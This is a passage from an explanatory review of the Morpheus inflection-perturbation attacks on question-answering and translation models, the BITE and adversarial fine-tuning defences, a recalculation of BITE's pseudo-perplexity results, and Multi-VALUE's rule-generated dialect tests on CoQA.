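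Random inflections did far more damage in translation than on SQuAD, where they lowered scores by between 0.3% and 8.7%. They did a little over half as much damage as Morpheus to each translation system, compared with about 30% as much for BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0. The step-by-step search also mattered less. Choosing each word's form separately and then combining the choices lowered Transformer-big's score to 20.85, almost as low as the full search did, whereas for SpanBERT the gap was about 5 points. Much of the damage in translation seems to add up word by word, rather than depend on an especially harmful combination.

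### Unrelated French and untranslated English

The most striking failure came from a news report that "Israeli warplanes struck a target inside the Syrian port city of Latakia". Morpheus changed "struck" to "strikes" and, later in the sentence, "Fox News" to "Foxes News". Transformer-big had translated the original well. Its translation of the altered sentence was grammatical French but kept only "Thursday" from the source. It said that Nicolas Sarkozy, the former French president, announced on Thursday that Nicolas Sarkozy had travelled to the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

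Researchers call such output a hallucination, meaning a translation whose content is unrelated to the source text. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) links hallucinations that follow a small change in the source to the model's memorisation of rare training examples. Memorisation would be consistent with a stock sentence about a French president, though nobody has tested it on this case. Tan and colleagues saw more sentences about Sarkozy when chrF guided the search, but they published no count of unrelated translations under either score.

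The altered sentences made Transformer-big repeat the English input word for word in 1.4% of the test set, or about 42 sentences. For the convolutional model it was 3%, or about 90 sentences. For example, the model correctly translated the headline "Intersex children pose ethical dilemma", but repeated the English when Morpheus changed it to "Intersex child posing ethical dilemma".

Tan and colleagues think the likely cause is that each system uses a single vocabulary of subword pieces for both English and French. This helps with names, which are often the same in both languages, but it also lets the system write English when it should be writing French.

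The copying may also come from the training data. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018) found that between 1.1% and 2.0% of the sentence pairs in two standard training sets, one of them the English-French set from the same 2014 competition, had a "translation" that was mostly a copy of the source. A convolutional model trained on the English-French data copied about 2.9% of unaltered sentences. Ott and colleagues counted any output that shared at least half its words with the source, a looser test than word-for-word repetition, so their rate is not strictly comparable with Tan and colleagues' rate. Tan and colleagues gave no copying rate for the original sentences, so it is impossible to say how many of the convolutional model's copies the altered inflections caused.

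The two explanations are compatible, since a shared vocabulary makes copying possible and the model can learn to copy from training pairs whose target copies the source. Ott and colleagues also found that the model rarely starts to copy, but once it has copied about three pieces it almost certainly continues. A small change near the start of a sentence might therefore be enough to trigger copying. All four copied sentences that Tan and colleagues print have an altered word among the first four, which is consistent with this, though four chosen examples are weak evidence. A direct test would be to remove the copied pairs from the training data, keep the shared vocabulary and run Morpheus again.

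Copying accounts for very little of the fall in BLEU. Even if every copied sentence scored 0, that would explain only about 0.6 points (43.16 × 0.014) of Transformer-big's 22.6-point loss.

### How a correct translation loses points

Suppose the original sentence is "Israeli planes struck a target Thursday night" and the reference is "Des avions israéliens ont frappé une cible jeudi soir". Morpheus changes "struck" to "strikes". Read as Standard English with a slip in agreement, the new sentence is in the present tense, and a good translation is "Des avions israéliens frappent une cible jeudi soir". (These sentences are constructed, and shorter than the one in the paper.)

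The new translation has eight words, and seven of them occur in the reference. Five of its seven word pairs match, three of its six three-word sequences and one of its five four-word sequences. It is also one word shorter than the reference, so the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 9/8), or 0.88. The score is

BLEU = 100 × 0.88 × (7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 1/5)^(1/4) = 44

A correct translation of the altered sentence scores 56 points lower than the 100 that a system would have scored by translating the original exactly as the reference does.

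Changing an English inflection can change several words in a faithful French translation, because French articles and adjectives agree with their noun. In the headline about intersex children, Morpheus changed two English words. A faithful translation, "Un enfant intersexuel posant un dilemme éthique", differs from the model's earlier French in four of its seven words. In question answering, by contrast, the answer "2018" is still right after "scheduled" becomes "schedule". This difference between the tasks probably explains much of the gap between their random baselines.

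The search favours these losses because it can lower BLEU by changing a sentence so that its correct translation differs more from the old reference. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) had warned in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* that an altered input exposes a weakness only if the expected output should stay the same. They also found that chrF matched human judgements of similarity better than BLEU did, since BLEU treats two forms of one word as different words. Scoring with chrF would reduce the penalty for "frappent" but not remove it.

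Low BLEU scores are hard to interpret even without altered inflections. Ott and colleagues collected ten extra human translations for 500 of the newstest2014 sentences. The human translators scored only about 45 against one another, roughly what Transformer-big scored on the original text. The convolutional model they tested scored 41.6 against the usual single reference and 81.5 against ten. More references always raise BLEU, so the higher score is not a more accurate one. However, when three professional translators compared the model's French with the reference, they preferred the model's version 46% of the time and the reference 42% of the time. Extra translations of the original sentence would do little to help score translations of an altered one, because nearly all of them would put "struck" in the past tense.

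If a CSE speaker writes "Israeli planes strike a target Thursday night", the bare verb may refer to the past. In that case, the reference translation of the original sentence is still correct, and a French translation in the present tense is an error. Whether a lower score reflects harm to dialect speakers therefore depends on what the writer meant, which is unknown for sentences altered by Morpheus because no person wrote them in that form.

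### Measuring the real failures

A corpus score of about 21 could come from thousands of slightly different translations or from a smaller number of very bad ones. The easiest failures to isolate are outputs that copy the English source instead of translating it. A program can count the words each output shares with its source, for both the original and the altered sentences, and the increase measures the additional copying.

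Identifying unrelated output takes readers of both languages, who should compare the French with the English the system actually received. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally for checking translations against the source, because a single reference records one translator's choice and departing from it need not be an error. Automatic checks may miss some cases. According to *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026), translations by large language models can be perfectly fluent and only partly detached from the source, which makes the invented part harder to detect.

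For changes of tense and number, the clearest evidence would come from new reference translations of the altered sentences. Any points that a system regained against these references would be points it had wrongly lost against the old one. The translators would need to know AAVE or CSE for the results to apply to that variety. Nobody seems to have made such references for the Morpheus sentences. Anastasopoulos (2019), in *An Analysis of Source-Side Grammatical Errors in NMT*, proposed a similar study of learners' English, with several translators working on both the original and the corrected text, but could not afford to run it. He noted that it is unknown how well people can translate ungrammatical text.

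Translating the French back into English and comparing the result with the altered sentence removes the need for reference translations. In *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out that a poor result may be the fault of the system that translates back, so they add a second round trip, starting from the French, to check that system separately. With altered inflections, even a perfect pair of systems would lose points, because "frappent" would probably come back as "strike", not as the ungrammatical "strikes".

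Learners' errors show the effects of ordinary mistakes better, because each sentence comes with a correction that approximates what the writer meant. Anastasopoulos ran a leading English-German system of 2018 on about 218,000 such sentences and compared its translations before and after correction. In sentences with a single error, the system recovered best from mistakes in verb inflection and subject-verb agreement, giving exactly the same German in 22% of cases, compared with 11% for the average type of error. This measure overstates the harm, since two different translations can both be right. But each additional error cut the share of identical translations by more than half, which suggests that a sentence with several altered words, as Morpheus often produces, is a much harder test than a sentence with one.

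Translation systems have also improved a great deal since 2020. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) tested English-French systems on text with typing errors and scored them with COMET, a trained metric that uses both the source and the reference. On clean text, a conventional model trained only on that language pair scored about one point below GPT-3.5. By the paper's estimate, swapping two neighbouring letters in every word would lower the conventional model's score by 71 points and GPT-3.5's by only 4. Typing errors don't change the intended meaning, so the original reference is still a fair basis for scoring. These results concern spelling, not inflection, but they make it unlikely that a current system would produce a sentence about Sarkozy when given "strikes".

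More robust systems may still make mistakes that are harder to notice. *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors* (2025) reports that translation models detect an ungrammatical word and shift their internal representation of it towards the grammatical form. This helps when a learner makes a mistake but could erase the habitual "be" of AAVE.

### The 2017 arrest

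Tan and colleagues cite the arrest of a Palestinian construction worker as an example of misinterpretation. In October 2017 he posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer at the Israeli settlement where he worked, with a caption meaning "good morning". Facebook's software translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to a Haaretz report summarised in *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (Arab News, 2017). No Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. Police had seen bulldozers used in attacks, but they released the man after a few hours, when they realised the mistake. A police spokeswoman confirmed the arrest and release, according to *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017). A Facebook engineering manager apologised in a statement to Gizmodo.

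The greeting was in colloquial Arabic. Readers discussing it on the linguistics blog Language Log, under *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), suggested that the software had confused the word with a similar one, or that the colloquial form was rare in the formal text it was trained on. If the second suggestion is right, the software failed on a dialect of Arabic rather than English. Facebook did not explain the error publicly. The officers had a readable translation and no sign that it was wrong. A French reader who saw only the Sarkozy sentence would be in the same position.

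## Two repairs: training on altered sentences and splitting words into base and inflection

In 2020 Tan and colleagues followed the Morpheus attack with two repairs. Adversarial fine-tuning gives an existing model extra training on altered sentences. Base-Inflection Encoding (BITE) leaves the training data unchanged and splits words into base and inflection before they reach the model. Both repairs undo most of the damage that Morpheus does to question answering, but less of the damage to translation. The researchers also reported that BITE makes a model better at handling real AAVE and CSE text, but that result largely disappears on recalculation.

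### Adversarial fine-tuning

The usual defence against an attack is to add the sentences that fooled the model to its training data. Running Morpheus on the whole SQuAD training set would have taken far too long, so Tan and colleagues reused what they had learned from attacking the much smaller test material:

1. Collect every altered sentence that lowered the model's score, and count how often each type of inflection (plural noun, -ing form, past participle and so on) occurs in the collection.
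2. Go through a training sentence and give each noun, verb and adjective a random inflection of the same part of speech, choosing the types with high counts more often.
3. Do this four times and keep the original as well, so that the training set has four altered copies of each clean sentence.
4. Train the model on the enlarged set for one more epoch, which is one full pass through the data.

The question "Which cities hosted the games?" might produce the altered copies "Which city hosting the games?" and "Which cities hosts the game?" (constructed examples). The right answer doesn't change, so the model has to give the same answer to all three.

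Tan and colleagues tested the repaired models on the altered sentences from the original attack, then ran Morpheus again to look for new weaknesses. The SpanBERT scores are F1 on answerable SQuAD 2.0 questions, and the Transformer-big scores are BLEU on English-French translation.

| Model | Extra epochs | Original text | First attack's sentences | Fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT | 0 | 88.52 | 69.47 | same |
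| SpanBERT | 1 | 86.80 | 85.17 | 82.76 |
| SpanBERT | 4 | 86.15 | 84.93 | 82.92 |
| Transformer-big | 0 | 43.16 | 20.57 | same |
| Transformer-big | 1 | 39.84 | 31.79 | 31.43 |
| Transformer-big | 4 | 40.60 | 31.99 | 30.82 |

The fresh attack is the harder test, because a model could learn to resist one set of altered sentences and still fail on others. It lowered SpanBERT's score by 4 points after one epoch of extra training, compared with 19 before. The extra training also lowered the score on unaltered questions by 1.7 points. Tan and colleagues picture answers as regions in a space. They explain the gain by saying that the altered copies create a buffer around each clean question, so a small change of wording no longer pushes it into the region for "no answer".

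Training on altered sentences gives most of its gain even when the inflections are chosen without knowing which ones fool the model. When Tan and colleagues chose inflections uniformly at random, SpanBERT lost 1.6% of its score on the first attack's sentences, against 1.9% when they followed the counts. Compared with random choice, following the counts gave scores about 2 points higher on answerable questions but a little over 1 point lower on the full question set. Exposure to varied inflections seems to matter more than the exact mix. A training set with the mix found in AAVE or CSE might therefore work about as well, but Tan and colleagues did not try one.

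The repair hurts performance on clean text more in translation. Transformer-big gained about 11 BLEU points under attack but lost 3.3 on clean text. Using less training data lowered the clean score further, to 36.59 with a quarter of the data and 30.90 with a twentieth.

The method itself probably causes the loss on clean text. Four out of five English training sentences now have random inflections, while their French translations are unchanged, so the model learns to rely less on English tense and number when choosing French tense and number. This raises BLEU on altered sentences, whose reference translations still match the original wording, and lowers it on clean ones. It would help a CSE speaker who writes "strike" about last Thursday, but make translations less accurate for people who use the present tense for present events.

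Information about the test data also leaked into training, because Tan and colleagues counted inflections in the same SQuAD and newstest2014 sentences that they later used for scoring. Only the proportions of each inflection type leaked, not the sentences, and uniform sampling did nearly as well on SQuAD. The effect there is therefore probably small, but they had no held-out test set to confirm this.

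They themselves compared the method to treating a symptom, because developers would have to repeat it for every dataset they train a model on. It also has the same limits as Morpheus, since the altered copies don't follow any dialect's grammar.

### Correcting the grammar first

Reviewers of the Morpheus paper suggested a different defence, running the input through a grammatical error correction system before passing it to the main model. Tan and colleagues agreed that this would probably help but did not test it. They objected to the expense, because a corrector is often another transformer, with its own training data to maintain, and would double the computing needed for each request. They feared that institutions with little money would skip it and leave minority users with worse service. Adversarial fine-tuning needs no extra computing once the model is in use.

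Cost is the weaker objection where dialect is concerned. A corrector trained on learners' mistakes would probably replace habitual "be" with "is", and the model behind it would then have no way to recover the habitual meaning. (Researchers later tested a related idea on large language models, rewriting prompts into Standard English.)

### The tokeniser explanation

BITE is based on Tan and colleagues' hypothesis that models misread altered inflections partly because the subword tokeniser ignores grammar when it splits words. "Go" and "went" share no pieces, and tokenisers can split regular verbs inconsistently too. A tokeniser might split "danced" into "dance" and "d" but "dancing" into "danc" and "ing", which gives the model two stems for one verb. If it also splits "entered" into "enter" and "ed", the past tense has two different endings.

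Tan and colleagues found that BERT's tokeniser split none of these words, because its vocabulary had a separate entry for each. This doesn't help, since separate entries have nothing in common either. On this account, when a model is given "Who seen the accident?", it gets an unfamiliar symbol in place of "saw", and nothing in the input connects the two.

Two results count against the tokeniser as the main cause. In the same researchers' tests, a BERT with the ordinary tokeniser scored 72.21 on altered SQuAD questions after adversarial fine-tuning, close to the 72.56 of a BERT with BITE, so the ordinary tokeniser does not stop a model from learning to handle altered inflections. Larger models also learn how the forms of a word are related. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) studied the lists of numbers that represent words inside the language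 model Llama-2-7b. After a suitable transformation, subtracting "code" from "coding" and adding "dance" gave "dancing". However, a model that has learned how two forms are related can still make errors when one of them appears in an unusual place.

### How Base-Inflection Encoding works

Tan and colleagues describe the encoding as a step that comes before the ordinary tokeniser:

1. Split the sentence at spaces and punctuation.
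2. Label each word's part of speech with an automatic tagger.
3. Replace each inflected noun, verb or adjective with its base form, followed by a symbol for the inflection.
4. Leave all other words as they are, including nouns, verbs and adjectives that are already in their base form.
5. Pass the result to the ordinary subword tokeniser, which still handles rare words.

The symbols are labels from the Penn Treebank, a widely used annotated collection of English text. VBD stands for a past-tense verb, VBN a past participle, VBG an -ing form, VBZ a third-person singular present verb and NNS a plural noun. Tan and colleagues replaced unused entries in BERT's vocabulary with the new symbols and then fine-tuned the model on its task as usual, so they didn't have to pretrain it again.

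One of the CORAAL interviewees quoted earlier ends the sentence about the grandmother's house with "and then we was moving". Encoded by hand, with the labels a careful human tagger would choose, the clause looks like this:

| Word | Label | After encoding |
|---|---|---|
| and | conjunction | and |
| then | adverb | then |
| we | pronoun | we |
| was | VBD | be VBD |
| moving | VBG | move VBG |

"And then we was moving" and the Standard English "and then we were moving" differ in agreement, but both reach the model as "and then we be VBD move VBG", because the Penn Treebank uses one label for both "was" and "were".

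Other AAVE forms still differ from Standard English after BITE processes them. "They seen it" becomes "They see VBN it", while "They saw it" becomes "They see VBD it", so the verb matches and only the symbol after it differs. "They run there yesterday" keeps a plain "run" if the tagger takes it for a present-tense form, where Standard English would have "run VBD". BITE cannot supply a missing possessive, as in "father mother house", or a missing copula.

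The inflection symbols also keep habitual "be" distinct from "is". "He be there" stays as it is, while "he is there" becomes "he be VBZ there". If the encoding only reduced words to their base forms, the two sentences would be identical.

The extra symbols make the text longer. About 18% of the words in the researchers' sample of Standard English were inflected, so the increase could be at most about 18%. In practice it generally stayed below 13%, because a tokeniser trained on encoded text makes better use of its vocabulary.

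### Results on altered sentences

Tan and colleagues tested BITE with the base version of BERT on SQuAD 2.0 and MultiNLI, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They ran Morpheus separately against each model, so it could search for the changes that hurt the BITE models most. The SQuAD figures are F1 scores on answerable questions, and the MultiNLI figures are percentages of correct decisions.

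| BERT version | SQuAD, original | SQuAD, altered | MultiNLI, original | MultiNLI, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokeniser | 74.58 | 61.37 | 83.44 | 58.70 |
| BITE | 74.50 | 71.33 | 83.01 | 76.11 |
| Ordinary tokeniser, adversarial fine-tuning | 79.07 | 72.21 | 83.86 | 83.87 |
| BITE, one more epoch on clean data | 75.46 | 72.56 | 82.21 | 81.05 |

On SQuAD, BITE cut the loss from 13 points to 3 and left the score on original questions unchanged. This improvement is expected because BITE neutralises exactly the kind of change that Morpheus makes. In the question about the suspended team, the attack turned "is scheduled to return" into "are schedule to returned". After encoding, "be", "schedule" and "return" are in the same places in both versions, and the search can affect only the symbols that follow them. The test therefore shows that BITE works against the changes it was designed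 for, but not how well it handles other features of a dialect.

Tan and colleagues argue that BITE does better than adversarial fine-tuning on unfamiliar subject matter. MultiNLI has a second test set drawn from kinds of text that are not in the training data. Under attack on that set, the fine-tuned model scored 75.77 and BITE with an extra epoch scored 81.04. On the first test set, however, the fine-tuned model scored 83.87 under attack, 0.01 higher than on unaltered sentences. An attack should not raise the score, so the model's 8-point drop between the two test sets may be partly a reporting error.

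For translation, the researchers trained Transformer-big from scratch on 4.3 million English-German sentence pairs and applied BITE to the English side. BITE raised BLEU from 14.71 to 17.77 on altered sentences and from 29.13 to 29.61 on clean ones. The model with BITE still scored 40% lower on altered sentences than on clean ones, compared with 50% lower for the model without it. METEOR, a translation score that also gives credit for matching word stems, showed smaller losses for both models, from 47.80 to 39.54 without BITE and from 48.31 to 41.58 with it. Some of the remaining loss will come from scoring the output for altered sentences against a translation of the original. With BITE, training reached its best point after 20,000 updates instead of 28,000.

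### Removing the grammatical symbols

Tan and colleagues tested how much the inflection symbols contribute by replacing all of them with a single dummy symbol. The input then showed that a word had been inflected but not how.

| Test | BITE, original | Dummy symbol, original | BITE, altered | Dummy symbol, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, answerable | 74.50 | 68.85 | 71.33 | 70.68 |
| SQuAD 2.0, all questions | 72.71 | 72.90 | 69.23 | 69.29 |
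| MultiNLI | 83.01 | 82.28 | 76.11 | 80.17 |
| English-German (BLEU) | 29.61 | 28.14 | 17.77 | 20.91 |

Replacing the inflection symbols with a dummy symbol made the MultiNLI and translation models more robust to attack. This is expected, because the inflection symbols are the main thing that Morpheus can still change. On clean text, however, the translation score fell below the 29.13 of the model with no encoding. German verbs and nouns need the tense and number that the dummy symbol omits.

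On SQuAD, the symbols made almost no difference to robustness. The figures for answerable questions are hard to trust because the dummy-symbol model scores higher on altered questions than on original ones, even though the alterations were chosen to lower its score. One of the two numbers may be a misprint.

Tan and colleagues conclude that some tasks need inflections more than others, and that the symbols let a model learn how much a task needs them. For AAVE, habitual "be" makes the argument for keeping the symbols stronger than the table suggests.

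### When the tagger is wrong

BITE depends on the tagger, which was trained on Standard English. The tagger labels 97.2% of words correctly on Wall Street Journal text but does worse on altered sentences. In "it could turns out even better", it tagged "turns" as a singular noun, so BITE treated the word as a base form and left it whole instead of splitting off the inflection. Tan and colleagues think that tagging errors like this also explain why the dummy-symbol models still performed slightly worse under attack.

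Misspellings cause errors too, which matters for forum posts and chat. The researchers suggest using a tagger that tolerates misspellings or training one on dialect text. They did not report how accurate their tagger was on AAVE or CSE, so it is unclear how much of a real dialect sentence BITE encodes as intended.

### Does it help with real dialect?

According to the abstract of *Mind Your Inflections!*, models with BITE generalise better to dialects with non-standard inflections, without any training on those dialects. Few question answering or translation datasets were available in AAVE or CSE, so Tan and colleagues instead measured BERT's pseudo-perplexity on dialect text.

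Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. A model that gives every word in a text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. It is usually computed for models that read from left to right. BERT reads in both directions, so researchers hide a word, ask the model to predict it from the words on either side, and combine the results. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, named the resulting measure pseudo-perplexity. Tan and colleagues hid a random 15% of the symbols, so their version is

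pseudo-perplexity = exp(L / (0.15 × N))

where L is the total loss on the hidden symbols (the sum of their negative log probabilities) and N is the number of words in the text.

They fine-tuned two BERT models, one with BITE and one without, on Standard English text from Wikipedia and a collection of books. Then they tested both on the CORAAL interviews and on 2.2 million lines from Hardware Zone, a Singaporean computer forum. BITE lowered the pseudo-perplexity from 13.92 to 9.84 for AAVE and from 92.58 to 52.67 for CSE.

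These falls come almost entirely from the choice of N. Tan and colleagues counted the words after encoding, so every inflection symbol counted as a word. For the AAVE interviews this raised N by 15%, from 1,144,803 to 1,320,730, while the total loss hardly changed (452,269 without BITE and 453,031 with it). The same loss spread over more words gives a lower average. For example, a ten-word sentence with a total loss of 30 has a perplexity of e^(30/10), or about 20. If encoding adds two symbols that add no loss, the perplexity falls to e^(30/12), or about 12, although the model is no better at predicting the sentence.

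The comparison changes if N is the number of words that the speakers actually produced:

| Text | Without BITE | With BITE, as reported | With BITE, original word count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAVE interviews | 13.92 | 9.84 | 13.99 |
| CSE forum | 92.58 | 52.67 | 89.92 |
| Standard English | 7.72 | 7.92 | 10.84 |

For AAVE the improvement vanishes, and for CSE it shrinks from 43% to 3%. On Standard English BITE now does clearly worse.

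The table above swaps the paper's two total losses for CSE, 30,910,290 without BITE and 31,110,740 with it, because the paper almost certainly lists them in the wrong order. In the printed order, the formula gives 89.92 and 54.05, not the reported 92.58 and 52.67. Swapping the losses gives both reported figures. If the printed order is right, BITE makes the CSE text slightly more surprising, raising the figure from 89.92 to 92.58. The difference is under 3% either way.

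An earlier version of Tan and colleagues' paper divided the total loss by the number of subword pieces. A reviewer pointed out that figures per subword piece are not comparable between tokenisers that split text differently, whereas figures per word are. The researchers replied that using the same word count for both models would be unfair to BITE, because its sequences are longer and each extra symbol adds to the total loss. They also noted that the vocabularies were nearly identical. As a compromise, they divided by the number of words after encoding.

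The extra loss should still count, because the inflection symbols hold the information that the endings held before, and a model without BITE also incurs loss for that information when it predicts "walked" rather than "walk". Salazar and colleagues recommend dividing by the number of words as a partial remedy when vocabularies differ, which would leave inflection symbols out of the count. Tan and colleagues cite Mielke's work for their choice, and Mielke's *Fair comparisons for generative language models* describes comparing models by total bits, which is the total loss in another unit. The *perplexity gap analysis* in the documentation of Marin, a project that trains open language models, follows the same principle by assigning each model's loss to the bytes of the original document.

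Even the recalculated figures may make BITE look better than it is. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) showed that pseudo-perplexity and similar measures make words that a tokeniser splits look too easy to predict. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and each part is easy to guess when the other two are visible. BITE splits every inflected word, so the model can infer from a visible VBD that the hidden word before it is a verb. The dummy symbol produced the lowest pseudo-perplexity on all three texts, which Tan and colleagues attributed to its predictability.

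They also tested a version that reduced words to their base forms without adding symbols, which makes the comparison cleaner because the word count stays the same. Pseudo-perplexity fell by 5% for AAVE (13.92 to 13.27) and by 8% for CSE (92.58 to 85.43), but rose by 2% for Standard English (7.72 to 7.87). Having fewer word forms should make Standard English easier to predict too, so the reductions may reflect a small benefit specific to dialect text. However, this version also removes the distinction between "he be there" and "he is there".

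These results concern only how surprising a text is to a model, and a model may still answer a less surprising question incorrectly. Much of the forum's difficulty comes from things other than inflection, such as loanwords, particles like "lah" and, probably, the names of hardware and software. Neither repair was tested on questions or translations from AAVE or CSE speakers.

### Tokenisers since 2020

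No leading English-language model is known to use an encoding like BITE. Most tokenisers still use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces of text. *Vocab Diet* (Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz, 2025) calls this method almost universal and notes that modern language models do not use earlier methods for adding morphology (the structure of words). Outside English, *Fanar* (2025), the report on an Arabic-centred AI platform, is an exception because it introduces a tokeniser that takes account of Arabic word structure.

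Larger vocabularies still list forms of the same word, such as "go" and "went", as unrelated entries. GPT-4's vocabulary, on which those of many later models are based, has about 24,600 entries that are whole English words. Reif and colleagues found that these reduce to 14,300 base forms once capital letters, inflections and derived words such as "walker" are set aside.

Reif and colleagues propose a method close to BITE, but their aim is to free vocabulary space for other words and languages. They delete inflected forms from the vocabulary and represent "walked" as the vector for "walk" plus a past-tense vector, which is the average difference between the vectors for verbs and their past forms. In the version published in 2026, they report freeing 10% to 40% of vocabulary entries.

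With its own weights unchanged, Llama-3-8B scored about the same on average (62.9 before, 62.1 after), but it did worse at question answering. Exact match fell from 22.1 to 18.5 on SQuAD and from 66.5 to 58.2 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Reif and colleagues suspect that their restructured vocabulary does not yet fit the way the model chooses its output words, and that more training would help. They did not test altered inflections or dialect.

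Their experiments also give some evidence on whether models need such help. Llama-3.1-8B treated the sum of the two vectors as the intended word for most inflected words in its vocabulary. In its early layers it did so for 96% of plural nouns and 81% of past-tense verbs. The pattern was weaker in models with larger vocabularies, which tended to store each inflected form as a separate item. Reif and colleagues caution that such models may still encode how the forms are related, but in a different way.

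The evidence is mixed on whether grammar-aware tokenisers improve models in general. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) compared 159 models in nine languages and tested 29 measures of tokeniser quality, including how well the cuts follow the structure of words. The choice of tokeniser affected performance, by up to about 5 percentage points on average in one group of English models, but no measure reliably predicted which tokeniser would do better. The models were small (about a billion parameters or fewer). The benchmarks in the overall score covered skills such as judging grammatical acceptability, common sense and question answering, so the study does not show whether a tokeniser that separated "go" from its past tense would help a model answer a question from a CSE speaker.

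## Conversational question answering in rule-generated dialect, 2023

Multi-VALUE, which Ziems and colleagues presented at the Association for Computational Linguistics meeting in July 2023, uses rules to convert Standard American English into versions of 50 English varieties, including AAVE and CSE. Unlike Morpheus, it is based on linguists' descriptions of dialects. When the researchers converted the questions in a conversational question answering test, two models' F1 scores fell by 5 to 6 points on AAVE and 13 to 16 on CSE. However, many of the changes the rules make do not involve inflection, and no CSE speaker checked the CSE questions.

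### How Multi-VALUE converts a sentence

Ziems and colleagues wrote rules for 189 of the 235 features in eWAVE. On average, the rules cover 86.6% of the features that eWAVE records for a variety. The researchers could not write rules for some features because written English lacks the information they need. For example, a few varieties have different pronouns for groups of two, three, and four or more, but a Standard English sentence often doesn't show the size of the group. The rules also don't change vocabulary, and none of them adds a particle such as "lah".

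The conversion works like this:

1. Software labels each word's part of speech and inflection and parses the sentence, which means working out how the words depend on one another (which noun is the verb's subject, for instance).
2. Each rule looks for the grammatical pattern that triggers it.
3. Where the pattern occurs, the rule applies with a probability equal to eWAVE's weight for the feature's rating in that variety (100%, 60% or 30% for an A, B or C), and never if the feature is absent or has no information.
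4. The rules run one after another on the same sentence.

The rule for the CSE passive needs the parse to identify the subject, the verb and the person who did the action. It turns "John was scolded by his boss" into "John give his boss scold" by putting "give" after the subject, followed by "his boss" and the verb in its base form.

The eWAVE ratings determine how often each rule applies. In eWAVE's *Datapoint Urban African American Vernacular English* entry, the linguist Walt Wolfram gave an A to plural forms of "you", such as "y'all", so that rule always applies. The past marker "been" has a B, so its rule applies 60% of the time. Using -ing forms with verbs such as "like" has a C, so that rule applies 30% of the time. For CSE, "you" in place of "your" has a D, so the tool never produces "you book".

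The researchers distribute the rules as a Python package, value-nlp, which records the rules it applies. Its demonstration changes "I talked with them yesterday" to "I done talked with them yesterday", for a variety spoken in the southeastern United States, and lists the rule as "completive_done". If a model fails on the new sentence, a user can look up what changed.

### One question in each dialect

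Both questions below are invented and were converted by hand using the examples Ziems and colleagues give for each rule. The package might also apply other rules.

"Who told you she likes her father's car?" can become "Who told y'all she like her father car?" in rule-generated AAVE.

| Rule | Change | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | you → y'all | pronoun |
| 77 | father's → father | inflection (possessive) |
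| 170 | likes → like | inflection (agreement) |
| 111 (60%) | told → been told | added marker |
| 88 (30%) | likes → is liking | inflection (-ing) and added "is" |

The converted question above leaves out rules 111 and 88. If the tool applies each rule independently, it leaves out both about 28% of the time (0.4 × 0.7). In other cases it can produce "been told", which can change the meaning. In their earlier work on AAVE, Ziems and colleagues translate "He been ate" as "He ate a long time ago". Adding "been" to a question about this morning's conversation would therefore change what the question is about, but the reference answer would stay the same.

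"Did the man that John called go to town?" can become "The man John call one go town?" in rule-generated CSE.

| Rule | Change | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| 229 | "did" disappears | missing auxiliary |
| 195 | "that" disappears, "one" follows the clause | relativiser |
| 132 | called → call | inflection (tense) |
| 216 | go to town → go town | missing preposition |

A relativiser links a noun to a clause describing it, as "that" does in the original. Only one of the four changes here concerns inflection. Together, rules 229 and 132 remove every sign that the question is about the past. CSE speakers do leave verbs unmarked, but usually when something else indicates the time, and the rules don't check for this.

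### The test on CoQA

For question answering, Ziems and colleagues used *CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018), a dataset of 127,000 questions from 8,000 conversations. In each conversation, two crowdworkers discussed a short passage, one asking questions and the other answering them. The questions average 5.5 words, about half the length of those in SQuAD. About a fifth of the answers are "yes" or "no", while SQuAD has no yes/no answers.

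Ziems and colleagues converted only the questions, leaving the passages and reference answers in Standard English. This imitates a user who asks in dialect about ordinary published text. They fine-tuned the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa on the original training questions, then scored them on the 7,983 development-set questions because the official test set is not public. The table shows F1, with relative decreases in brackets.

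| Questions | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 77.2 | 81.8 |
| Chicano English | 76.6 (0.8%) | 81.5 (0.4%) |
| Appalachian English | 74.4 (3.6%) | 79.1 (3.3%) |
| AAVE | 71.2 (7.8%) | 76.6 (6.4%) |
| Indian English | 70.8 (8.3%) | 76.1 (7.0%) |
| CSE | 61.5 (20.3%) | 68.8 (15.9%) |

The percentages here differ from those in the paper because the paper divides each loss by the dialect score instead of the original score. By that method, BERT's loss on CSE is 25.4%. The F1 scores are the same.

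Ziems and colleagues examined 30 errors for each dialect, all on questions that the model had answered correctly in Standard English. The causes included changes to tense, plural marking and other inflections, changes to word order, and the loss of pronouns, prepositions and auxiliaries. Some wrong answers were still of the right type, such as "no" for "yes" after a rule added a double negative. But when a rule removed "did" or "is" from a yes/no question, the model often replied with a noun phrase. For example, the CoQA question "Did she plan to have any visitors?" becomes "She plan to have any visitors?" A model that relies on the first word to recognise a yes/no question may then list the visitors instead of answering yes or no.

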